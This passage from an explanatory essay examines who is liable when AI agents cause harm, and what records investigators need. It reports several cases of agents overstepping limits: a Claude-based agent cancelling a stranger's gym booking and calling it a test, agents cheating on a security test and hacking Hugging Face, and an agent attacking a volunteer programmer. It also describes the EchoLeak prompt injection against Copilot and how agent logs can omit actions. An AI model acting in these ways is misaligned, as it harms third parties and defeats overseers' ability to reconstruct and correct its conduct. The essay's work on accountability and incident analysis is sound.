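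The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers' attention better and designed the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the cruise control. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention.

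Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admission did not automatically make him the only person responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). A developer that encourages people to trust its product too much, whether that product is a car or an AI agent, causes some of their carelessness. A jury that assigns each side a separate percentage of responsibility may find it hard to take this into account.

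McGee has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the crash on Chockler and Halpern's measure, and so does Tesla if the jury was right that a better design would have prevented it. The jury's roughly two-to-one split was therefore a judgement about whose conduct was worse. It was also fairer than the result of the criminal case over the Uber crash in Tempe, where only the driver faced charges.

The outcome depended heavily on who was hurt. The Marquette article notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla over the same defective design, a finding that he was 67% at fault would have left him with nothing in most states.

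The final amount is still uncertain. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs replied that the limit is a multiple of all the compensatory damages, which would leave the award unchanged (Michigan Public, 2025). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

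Tesla then appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeal court in July to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. It also reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

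### Should payment depend on fault?

Dividing damages by fault gives everyone a reason to be careful, because a careful party pays nothing. It works less well for people harmed when everybody was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If a well-tested agent with sensible permissions still cancels one wrong reservation in every 100,000, the people who lose those reservations have no careless party to sue.

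A company can still plan for such mistakes. *AI dog collars* (Fung, 2026) compares a chatbot's wrong answers to the errors of a statistical model that screens credit-card applicants. Nobody programs the individual mistakes, but people can estimate how often they will happen. A company that can estimate its agent's error rate can include the cost of errors in its prices, which a stranger on a waiting list cannot do.

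This is the main argument for strict liability, under which a party pays for certain kinds of harm without proof that it was careless. A German court moved partway towards strict liability in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business. A developer of AI agents could expect similar difficulty defending itself with a warning that agents make mistakes.

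Business groups object that strict liability would make companies pay for their customers' recklessness. In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies cite a Florida ruling that manufacturers do not have to insure the public against every injury their products cause. They argue that huge verdicts will lead companies to abandon features that save lives. They also point out that safety features carry their own risks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake needlessly and be hit from behind.

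The plaintiffs still had to prove that Tesla's design or warnings were defective, and Florida judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. A developer of AI agents could answer a similar claim by showing that no reasonable safeguard would have helped. That would be hard to show if the missing safeguard was a pause before deleting something, since products such as Kiro already ask for permission by default.

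The objection is stronger against full strict liability. If the seller of an agent always paid for the harm it did, users would have less reason to limit its access or watch what it was doing. Making users pay instead would give sellers less reason to prevent harm.

### Charging whoever could have prevented it most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society avoids spending more on safety than necessary.

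Which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost depends partly on who has control. Zhang and Xu compare how the parties' incentives change depending on who decides whether an AI agent may use an online account.

| Who decides | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|
| The platform | Users and agent companies invest too little in useful automation, because the platform can shut them out later |
| The user | Agent companies invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform or on other people |
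| A certification scheme | Agent companies have a reason to meet the safety standard, because the platform must admit agents that meet it |

These results come from an economic model with illustrative numbers, not from real disputes. The table allocates control over access, not liability, but liability should probably follow control. A platform that can turn away any agent is often well placed to prevent harm. If a certification scheme forces the platform to admit an agent, the case for holding liable the company that had the agent certified is stronger, although the platform should still answer for flaws in its own system.

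This approach can produce unfair results when the easiest precaution is one that nobody should have to take. Scott Shambaugh could easily have avoided MJ Rathbun's attack by accepting its code, but it would be absurd to make him bear the harm for that reason. A court would first have to decide which precautions each party owed to the others, which brings back much of the argument about fault. It would also need to know what the alternatives cost, and the companies involved usually have that information.

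### Naming one party in advance

A simpler solution is for the law or a contract to designate one party to answer for an agent, regardless of who was careless. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan finds historical precedents in Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols and rivers. All have had legal personality, but each had human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). AI agents reverse this arrangement because they can act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them.

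The obvious risk is another moral crumple zone. In a September 2026 survey of AI experts by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, 72% agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One expert, Amit Shah, called the idea of an autonomous decision maker "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles replies that naming a single human owner may just move the blame to the nearest employee.

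Designating the organisation avoids much of this problem. An employer already has to pay for most mistakes employees make at work, so an approver's carelessness usually becomes part of the deployer's share. The company can still discipline a manager who approved a deletion without reading the request, but a customer who lost data doesn't have to work out which manager was responsible.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

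Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed a way to decide when an owner should be held responsible for an AI system. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the law's treatment of dogs and similar animals already provides a suitable framework.

Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the proposal draws on medieval English law. Working dogs could be dangerous, but they had owners whom the law could hold responsible. People tolerated foxes, which were wild but not very dangerous, and hunted down wolves. The researchers sort AI systems similarly, by the risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

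| | Someone is accountable | No one is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's business-advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf, such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

If AI systems are compared to animals, the owner of a Pomeranian corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation in addition to a responsible owner. For foxes, the law might hold a creator liable only for deliberately releasing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. Wolves are the hard case because regulators might find nobody to hold responsible under existing law.

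The scheme is easy to remember and correctly puts little weight on how intelligent a system is. But "domestication", as the researchers use the word, refers to how well a system responds to the person or company using it, not to whether it has an owner. Farrar's example of something close to a wolf is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents surprised the people who made them, but everyone knew who owned them. Calling such a system a wolf could help its owner escape liability just when the owner most needs to answer for it.

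The abstract of *Charter of the AI Forest*, by Boddy and colleagues, distinguishes cases in which the principal is obscured from those in which there is no principal (Legal Theory Blog, *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, 2026). MJ Rathbun had a principal who was hiding, so better identification would have helped Shambaugh, but it would do nothing about an agent that had no one behind it.

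An agent can also move between categories. OpenClaw looks like a fox because it is open-source software that anyone can modify. But once someone runs a copy for their own purposes, that copy has an owner. Its risk then depends largely on what the owner gives it access to. The same program might be a Pomeranian when it books gym classes and a pit bull when it controls a company's bank account.

### Who would pay in the gym case?

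The four principles lead to different people.

| Principle | Who pays the stranger | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The user and the booking company, and possibly the makers of OpenClaw and Anthropic | The stranger has to prove what each did wrong |
| Strict liability | The user, if the rule applies to whoever runs the agent | The booking company has no reason to fix its system |
| Cheapest avoider | The booking company | The user has little reason to supervise his agent |
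| One designated party | Whoever the law has named, most likely the user or the gym | That party may have done nothing wrong |

Under a fault rule, the user's share of responsibility would depend partly on the disputed order of events. The booking company could probably have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Its system already checked identity for other requests, so adding the same check to cancellations would probably have cost little, and it would have stopped human intruders as well as AI agents. The Harvard proposal favors holding the user responsible, because the agent was low-risk and had an identifiable owner.

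No single rule for dividing responsibility among developer, deployer, user and approver is fully satisfactory. It makes more sense to use one rule for the injured person's claim and another for dividing the cost afterwards. The injured person should be able to claim from a single party that is easy to find and able to remedy the harm. That party could then recover money from the others according to their fault, so all of them would still have a reason to be careful.

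In this case the gym is probably the best candidate to take the first step, even though it may be the least to blame. The stranger was already its customer and had no way of knowing that an AI agent was involved. The gym could easily restore the place on the waiting list, and it could probably find the user through his account. When the person harmed has no such business to turn to, as in Shambaugh's case, the deployer is the natural choice.

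The gym would then have to prove its own claim against the user or the booking company. To do that, it would need to know what the user had asked for and what the agent had done, in what order. Most of that evidence was in the user's messages.

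## The record needed to reconstruct the chain

If the gym sued the user, his messages would be its best evidence, but it would need more. The messages contain what he asked for and what the agent reported back. They probably don't include every command that reached the booking system, or the default instructions from OpenClaw's makers. A chain record is all the evidence someone can later use to reconstruct the objective, the delegation, the actions and the remedy. It will usually be scattered, because no single party sees the whole chain. What it should include depends on what an investigator has to find out.

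### What an investigator has to find out

To establish the objective, an investigator needs the exact instructions at every layer, as they stood when the agent acted. A paraphrase can hide the point in dispute. Information Age reports that the gym user asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list, and a paraphrase could turn that question into an order.

The investigator also needs a dated history of changes to the system's instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its standing instructions. Users could not have found the cause in their own requests. Such a history for MJ Rathbun's personality file would have shown when the combative lines appeared, and perhaps whether the operator or the agent added them.

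The record of the delegation should identify who gave which agent access to what, with what limits and until when. A signed credential could hold much of this. The record should also show which permissions were active at the time, since these can differ from what anyone intended. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, describe how this happens in healthcare. An employee who is cleared to see patients' records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who is not. The colleague can now access the records through the agent, although the colleague's own account has not changed.

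The record of an approval should include the approver's name, the time, what they saw on the screen, what test results or past incidents they knew about, and how long they took. With only a name and a time, a reviewer can't tell whether someone made an informed decision to let an agent delete a database or carelessly approved it as their fiftieth request of the afternoon.

To reconstruct the actions, the investigator needs the versions of the model and the agent software, everything the model received, each command it sent to a tool and each result that came back. If the agent passed work to other agents, the investigator needs their records too. The record should also include refusals and warnings. If an agent was refused access three times before it got in another way, its user had three chances to notice, provided the user could see the refusals.

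The remedy is the part of the record people are most likely to leave out, because by then they have stopped thinking about the agent. The record should include when someone noticed the harm, whom they told, and what they reversed, paid for or changed. *AIR* (2026), which tests a system for handling incidents caused by AI agents, scores detection, recovery and the prevention of a repeat separately, and it makes sense to record them separately too. In the gym case, the user discovered the harm, the attempt at recovery failed, and the published accounts don't make clear whether the booking company has fixed the flaw.

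### Finding out why the agent did it

The most detailed proposal for such records is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). It draws on the study of aviation and industrial accidents, where investigators expect to find a chain of causes, and distinguishes three kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Likely example in the gym case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
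| System factors | Training, standing instructions and the software around the model | OpenClaw did not stop before a live cancellation | Documentation, exact versions, logs of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The booking system let anyone cancel a reservation | The user's messages, details of the tool and its errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent treated a live command as a test | The model's written reasoning and its outputs |

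"Cognitive" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. The examples are guesses that can be tested only with the evidence in the last column.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed, to show how much depends on that evidence. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. It is clear from public information that Copilot's filters missed both the malicious email and the harmful output, but not whether the model mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first failure would call for better marking of where text came from, while the second would suggest a problem with training. The model's written reasoning might help investigators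 tell which occurred, though it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

An investigator may also want to rerun the incident, which requires the same model version, settings and inputs, and sometimes access to the company's private code. The company's change log can narrow the search for a cause but may not identify it. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial and might have caused the problem only in combination.

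Public databases of AI incidents contain hardly any of this, because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. One of them includes the gym case. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes the agent cancelling the reservation "to move its owner up the waitlist". The agent called the cancellation a test, and under Yao's questions this difference could affect who is liable. Such a database is useful for counting incidents, but nobody should use it to judge an individual case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also warns that collecting incidents is not enough to produce learning or reduce risk.

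The three kinds of cause in Ezell and colleagues' scheme don't clearly cover poor supervision. The scheme includes excessive access to tools, but has no obvious place for a manager who gives one reviewer sixty changes an hour. Ezell and colleagues do mention an aviation system that classifies causes at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions for it, poor supervision and the organisation. Their narrower focus is understandable because they want to know why the agent failed. Deciding who should answer for the failure also requires information about supervision, so a chain record needs its own entries for delegation and remedy.

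### Where one agent hands over to another

Records are most likely to have gaps where work passes between companies. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, describes an agent built by company X that hands part of a task to an agent built by Y, which calls on a third built by Z. The first agent may pick the others while it is working, in which case no person chose the combination, and the deployer may not know the other two were involved. If the harm comes from how the three interacted, an injured person has little chance of proving which one caused it.

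Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff of four things:

- which agent acted;
- what instructions it received;
- what it produced;
- which developer built it.

In the cloud-storage example, a manager asks for a lower bill and the third agent in the chain deletes the company's tax records. With these entries, an investigator could see the manager's request become "find files nobody needs", then a list of files nobody had opened for a year, then an order to delete them. The mistake was in the second step, which treated unopened files as unneeded. Without a record of that handoff, the third agent would seem to be at fault because it deleted the files.

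The list identifies each agent's developer but not its deployer. In the gym case, an investigator using it would have been able to identify the makers of OpenClaw, but not the person in Melbourne who set the agent to work. Each entry should also include the deployer, the permissions that came with the task, and a reference number shared by the whole job. Without that number, it may be impossible to match logs from different companies, even if each company's logs are perfect. A project called OpenTelemetry has done some of the technical groundwork by publishing common conventions for tracing agents' actions and tool calls.

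Srinivasan treats identity as the foundation, because even perfect logs are of little use if the logged agent can't be connected to anyone. A company may not know how many agents it has. Nearly all the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed said that a list of agents and their owners has to come first. They interviewed only ten, and both researchers work for Credo AI, which supplies AI-governance tools, but it is hard to see how anyone could investigate an unlisted agent.

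### Naming the person or the algorithm

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires an investment firm that reports a trade to its regulator to identify the person or computer algorithm behind it, on the grounds that either may be responsible for market abuse.

Suppose a client lets a firm choose the client's investments. A fund manager at the firm decides to buy 10,000 shares, and a program decides which exchanges to send the order to. The manager's identifier goes in field 57 of the report, for the investment decision, and the program's goes in field 59, for execution. If a program had chosen the shares, its identifier would go in field 57 instead of the manager's. If the client had chosen them, the firm would not have to name a decision-maker of its own.

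Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. In the handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, *Article 8 Identification of person or computer algorithm* requires each algorithm's identifier to be unique to its code or trading strategy. The firm must use the identifier consistently and never reassign it. When a person and an algorithm are both involved in executing a trade, the FCA's *Article 9 Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution* requires the firm to name whichever is primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand.

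A regulator can use an identifier to work out where to start asking, but not to learn why the program bought the shares. Much of the remaining evidence comes from requirements in a companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Before a firm uses a new trading algorithm to place orders, a person designated by senior management must authorise it, and the firm must set limits on such things as the value and number of its orders. The firm must be able to determine what each material change to the software was, when it happened, who made it and who approved it. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel orders in an emergency. A firm that buys the software from someone else remains fully responsible for meeting these rules.

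Much of this would suit AI agents. A record of permission changes, for instance, would show who made the role involved in the Kiro outage too broad. Setting the criteria for primary responsibility in advance has much the same merits and risks as naming one accountable person for each agent.

Other parts would not carry over so easily. A trade is a standard event with a price, a quantity and a time, so it fits on a form. An AI agent can do things that the form's designers would not have foreseen, such as attacking a volunteer programmer. A trading algorithm's identifier also refers to its code or strategy, whereas two copies of OpenClaw running the same model can behave differently because their users have given them different instructions. An agent's identifier would therefore have to be tied to a saved copy of those instructions, updated whenever the agent edited them. Trading firms are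 also licensed, which gives a regulator some power over them that it lacks over a private individual using an agent.

The rule has at least lasted, and the European Commission's *RTS on record keeping* (2025) applied it to companies that trade crypto-assets. In its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) looked for reporting requirements that firms could do without. The person-or-algorithm fields are not on ESMA's list of fields it proposes to stop policing, but this is weak evidence of their value because the list covers only optional fields.

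### Flight recorders and inquiries without blame

Airliners carry two recorders built to survive a crash. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the other stores cockpit sound. Together they let investigators compare what the aircraft did with what the crew said and heard. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents would be a log of its commands and their results, and a copy of the accompanying messages and reasoning.

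An accident in 2024 shows the limits of such recorders. On 5 January, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. The more important gap was in Boeing's factory records. The NTSB found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at the factory had opened the panel months earlier so that others could repair some rivets, but Boeing could find no record of its removal. No recorder on the aircraft could have supplied that information. Similarly, a complete log of an AI agent's commands won't show who decided that it could run unattended.

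Aviation also has rules that encourage people to speak openly to investigators. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts generally admit its investigators' factual findings. The NTSB also publishes transcripts of relevant cockpit conversations but not the recordings. The idea is that people tell investigators more if their answers are less likely to be used against them. In the gym case, the user talked freely to a journalist, while the companies, which had more to lose, said almost nothing. Their technical staff might have said more in a confidential inquiry.

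But someone still has to compensate the people harmed. On most international flights, the airline owes compensation for a passenger's death or injury up to a set sum, even if it was not at fault. A bereaved family therefore doesn't depend on the accident investigators to establish a basic claim. The stranger on the waiting list has no such right, so a no-blame inquiry alone would produce a useful report about booking software but no compensation for the stranger. Such an inquiry also doesn't prevent others from assigning blame, as the prosecution of Uber's driver after the Tempe crash showed.

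A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas the person harmed by an AI agent may never know that an agent was involved. Plane crashes are also rare enough for a team of specialists to spend a year on each one. Nobody will do that for a place in a gym class, so inquiries would have to focus on the most serious incidents, or on a selection of minor ones that seem to have the same cause.

### A chain record for the gym booking

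Applying the questions to the gym case gives a record like the one below. "Public" means that the press or a government agency has published the entry, relying mostly on the user's account. "Presumably logged" means that one of the parties would normally have the entry, but no outsider has confirmed this. "Lost" includes things that nobody seems to have written down.

| Question | Entry | Status |
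|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | | |
| What did the user ask for? | A place in a popular class, and whether the agent could move him up a waiting list | Public in outline; exact words presumably logged by OpenClaw |
| What standing instructions applied? | Unknown | Presumably logged on the user's computer |
| **Delegation** | | |
| Who let the agent use the booking system? | The user | Public |
| On what evidence? | Months of trying out the agent | Public, but any assessment of the risks is lost |
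| With what limits and expiry? | None reported | Lost |
| Who approved the cancellation? | Nobody | Public |
| **Action** | | |
| Which model? | Claude, version disputed | Presumably logged by OpenClaw and Anthropic |
| Did the request or the cancellation come first? | Accounts differ | Presumably logged by OpenClaw |
| What command did the agent send? | A cancellation of the first person's place | Public in outline; exact command presumably logged by OpenClaw and the booking company |
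| What purpose did the agent state beforehand? | Unknown | Lost, unless OpenClaw or Anthropic kept the model's reasoning |
| What did the booking system refuse? | The attempt to put the stranger back | Public |
| **Remedy** | | |
| How did the user find out? | The agent told him | Public; time presumably logged |
| Who else was told? | The software provider and the ABC, but apparently not the stranger | Public |
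| What was reversed or paid? | Nothing reported | Public |
| What was changed? | Unknown | Presumably logged by the booking company |

The public entries are enough to support the stranger's claim, but not to divide the cost between the user and the companies. The two most useful facts for dividing it are the order of events and the agent's stated purpose, and both would be in the log on the user's side. The booking company's log would include the time the cancellation arrived, but not what the user had typed a minute earlier.

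The missing entries become harder to recover with time. Sharma places the incident a week before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, so it happened some time before the ABC reported it on 10 August. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. If similar terms applied here and the conversation was not flagged, Anthropic's copy had probably been deleted by September.

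### Who should keep it, and for how long?

An agent's user, deployer and developers may each have a reason to delete or withhold an embarrassing log. It is therefore unwise to give any one of them the whole record, as the dispute over Tesla's crash data in the Benavides case shows. Giving it to a government or a new central archive would avoid that conflict of interest, but it would create a huge store of private messages that could be stolen.

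It seems better for each party to keep its own part of the record, labelled with the shared reference number, and to preserve it as soon as anyone reports harm. If two parties logged the same command, an investigator can compare the copies as one way to test whether a record is genuine. But someone has to report the harm first. A company that cancels or deletes something at an agent's request could help by notifying the person affected and including the reference number. In the gym case, an automatic cancellation email would have helped the stranger more than any archive.

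How long to keep the record depends on how long the harm takes to appear. Thirty days is enough for a wrong hotel booking, but a company may not notice that its tax records were deleted until the following spring. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a short initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the agent is doing something risky, such as making purchases from a user's account. Financial firms must keep their records for five years. ESMA's proposals would keep that requirement but would normally require firms to correct past reports only as far back as three years, because older corrections are rarely worth the effort. A similar split might work for agents, with a full log kept for a few months and a much smaller record of payments, deletions and approvals kept for several years.

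Some customers have agreements under which the model's developer stores nothing. They may have good reasons, such as protecting medical files, but a deployer that chooses such an agreement should keep its own log. Otherwise, it will have no evidence to support its account of what happened.

### Who may see it?

A complete log of an agent's work can include its user's emails, location and bank details, along with personal information about people who never agreed to have it logged. The gym user's log, for example, contains an identifier for the stranger. A complete log may also contain trade secrets, such as a developer's standing instructions or the code around its model.

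Ezell and colleagues deal with this by separating what goes into an incident report from what companies keep for investigators. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and a description of the tools. Investigators could ask for the rest and, in serious cases, examine the model itself on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. This protects secrets reasonably well, but Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that confidential investigations may never lead to public accountability. Regulators might also lack the expertise to understand what they are shown. The researchers suggest publishing part of the data or regular reports on trends.

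The injured person should get more information than the public does. Someone in the stranger's position needs to know what happened to their reservation, that an agent did it, and whom to claim from. They can be told this without disclosing the user's other messages or Anthropic's training methods. If the case goes to court, a judge can order the parties to disclose more confidentially, as judges often do with trade secrets. A developer that relies on an instruction in its defence should have to let the other side read it.

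Companies also worry that their records will be used against them. Ezell and colleagues report that uncertainty about liability can discourage firms from documenting incidents. The law could reduce this fear by protecting what employees tell a safety inquiry, as aviation does, without protecting the underlying log. It could also let courts draw unfavourable conclusions when a company lacks a log it should have kept, so that keeping no records would no longer be the safest policy.

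### What it would cost a small deployer

Storing the text is cheap. A million words take up about six megabytes, about the size of one or two phone photos. Screenshots of everything an agent sees would need far more space. Most of the expense comes from protecting the record, deciding what to delete and finding the relevant part when somebody complains.

Experience in finance suggests that badly coordinated rules would add a great deal to this cost. Banks and other firms often have to report the same transaction several times under different EU laws. ESMA (2026) estimates that reporting each transaction only once would cut firms' recurring costs by 22% to 24% and save between €250 million and €1 billion a year. Even the lowest estimate implies total recurring costs of at least €1 billion a year. If banks, hospitals and shops each get their own format for agents' logs, companies that work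 with all three will pay for the same kind of duplication.

ESMA also has a useful idea about who should do the reporting. When a financial firm and an ordinary company agree a derivatives contract, the financial firm would generally report it for both of them and be liable for the report. The company would have to supply only what the financial firm couldn't be expected to know, and would be responsible for the accuracy of that information. By analogy, a business that sells an agent as a service could keep most of the record for its customers. A florist who used the service would need to record only why she had given the agent access to her customer list, and who had agreed to it.

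This works less well for OpenClaw, because its makers give away a program that runs on other people's computers. They can't keep the log, but they could ship the program with logging switched on, store the log in a format an investigator could read, and have the program show a warning before anyone turns logging off. The user would then have only one file to preserve.

How much of a record a person has to keep should depend on what their agent can do to other people. The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access. Someone who follows that advice and lets an agent look up class times, but not book or cancel anything, needs almost no record.

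## How far the record can be trusted

A user who keeps every file may still be unable to prove much from them. The log may omit some of the agent's actions. A complete log may not show which step caused the harm, and even when the step is obvious, the agent's stated reason for it may be wrong. An investigator has to check for each of these three problems separately.

### Is anything missing?

Companies often protect a log with a hash chain. Each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the codes that follow, which reveals the change. But the chain can't reveal actions that were never logged, because they leave no gap in it (*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, 2026).

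*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. In the gym case, OpenClaw would keep the first kind of log and the booking company the second.

Entries also go missing without any dishonesty, because the programs that pass them along can crash. If two logs cover the same work, an investigator can estimate how much both missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the agent's log lists 80 commands, the booking system's log lists 60, and 48 appear in both. The estimated total is:

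80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The two logs contain 92 different commands between them, so about eight are probably in neither.

The calculation works only if the logs lose entries independently. If a crash stops both at once, both miss the same commands and the estimate is too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* tested a method of this kind on a running system by killing and restarting the programs that relayed the logs. With the two logs alone, the estimated range was right in only 10 of 277 runs. The missing actions could be counted only with a record of what had changed by the time the agent finished. After an agent deletes files, an investigator should therefore compare the files with a backup as well as read the log.

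### Which step caused the harm?

An agent's log can run to hundreds of steps, so developers increasingly ask another AI model to find the mistake, a task researchers call failure attribution. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each run and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The model being tested reads the log and tries to identify the same error and agent. In the benchmark, "responsible" describes the agent that made the decisive error, but only in Hart's causal sense.

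In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films. A second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, so the team answered five instead of six. That oversight, at step 16, was the decisive error, although the wrong answer didn't appear until step 19.

The best of the original methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. Accuracy at identifying the step was much lower, at 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*). *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised these figures to 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Its method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

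DeFA did better still on 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, with 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step. This benchmark creates failures by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. The right answer is therefore certain, but the injection can leave clues that a real accident would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple program could pick out 95% to 100% of the errors from the wording of each step's reasoning in isolation. DeFA may not depend on such clues, but its score of about 50% on the older benchmark is a safer guide to real incidents.

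Older benchmarks have their own shortcuts. Naagarajan and Streif found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they tested. They could confirm the decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures by customer-service agents. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing, so no single action had made success impossible. The failure to tell the stranger about the lost gym place was also an omission, so a search for a faulty command would miss it.

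Attribution improves with fuller logs. The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this omission made at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. On 220 new failures, the model identified the faulty step 30% of the time with complete logs, up from 17% without them.

Experts disagree too. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement on the step scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of this disagreement is about duties rather than facts. Chen and colleagues' rules assign a failure to the agent that had the job of catching a mistake, not the agent that made it. In the cloud-storage example, that would move the blame from the agent that listed unopened files as unneeded to any agent assigned to check the list, though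 a different rule could reasonably blame the first agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore accepts several expert answers for the same failure.

### Changing one step and running it again

The natural way to test whether a step caused a failure is to change that step, leave everything before it alone, and see what happens. Reading the log can only suggest the answer. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this into a procedure:

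1. Restore the agent's surroundings to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the agent's action with a corrected one and let the same agent carry on. Do this five times.
3. Repeat the exercise with the original action, also five times.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

The third stage works like a placebo in a drug trial, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any help.

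In one example, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed because its email to the customer left something out. Most of the AI models that examined the run proposed a better email. With most of these corrections, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with once out of five with the original email, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model attributed the failure to a refund one step earlier. With its correction, the agent never succeeded, compared with three times out of five without it. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models achieved an average gain of 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

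A successful repair does not prove that the replaced step was the original cause, because a later action can sometimes rescue a run that went wrong much earlier, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They could also restore their simulated shop exactly because it was deterministic, whereas real systems are harder to restore.

One obstacle is randomness. A model may choose differently each time it faces the same situation, and the software around it can vary as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, demonstrated the problem in a test environment with no AI model. They saved the environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each. Copies from the same point always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, and at 20 when the simulated tools failed more often. The saved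 files had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, the copies matched the original run. An investigator who sees five identical reruns could easily conclude, wrongly, that they reproduce what happened.

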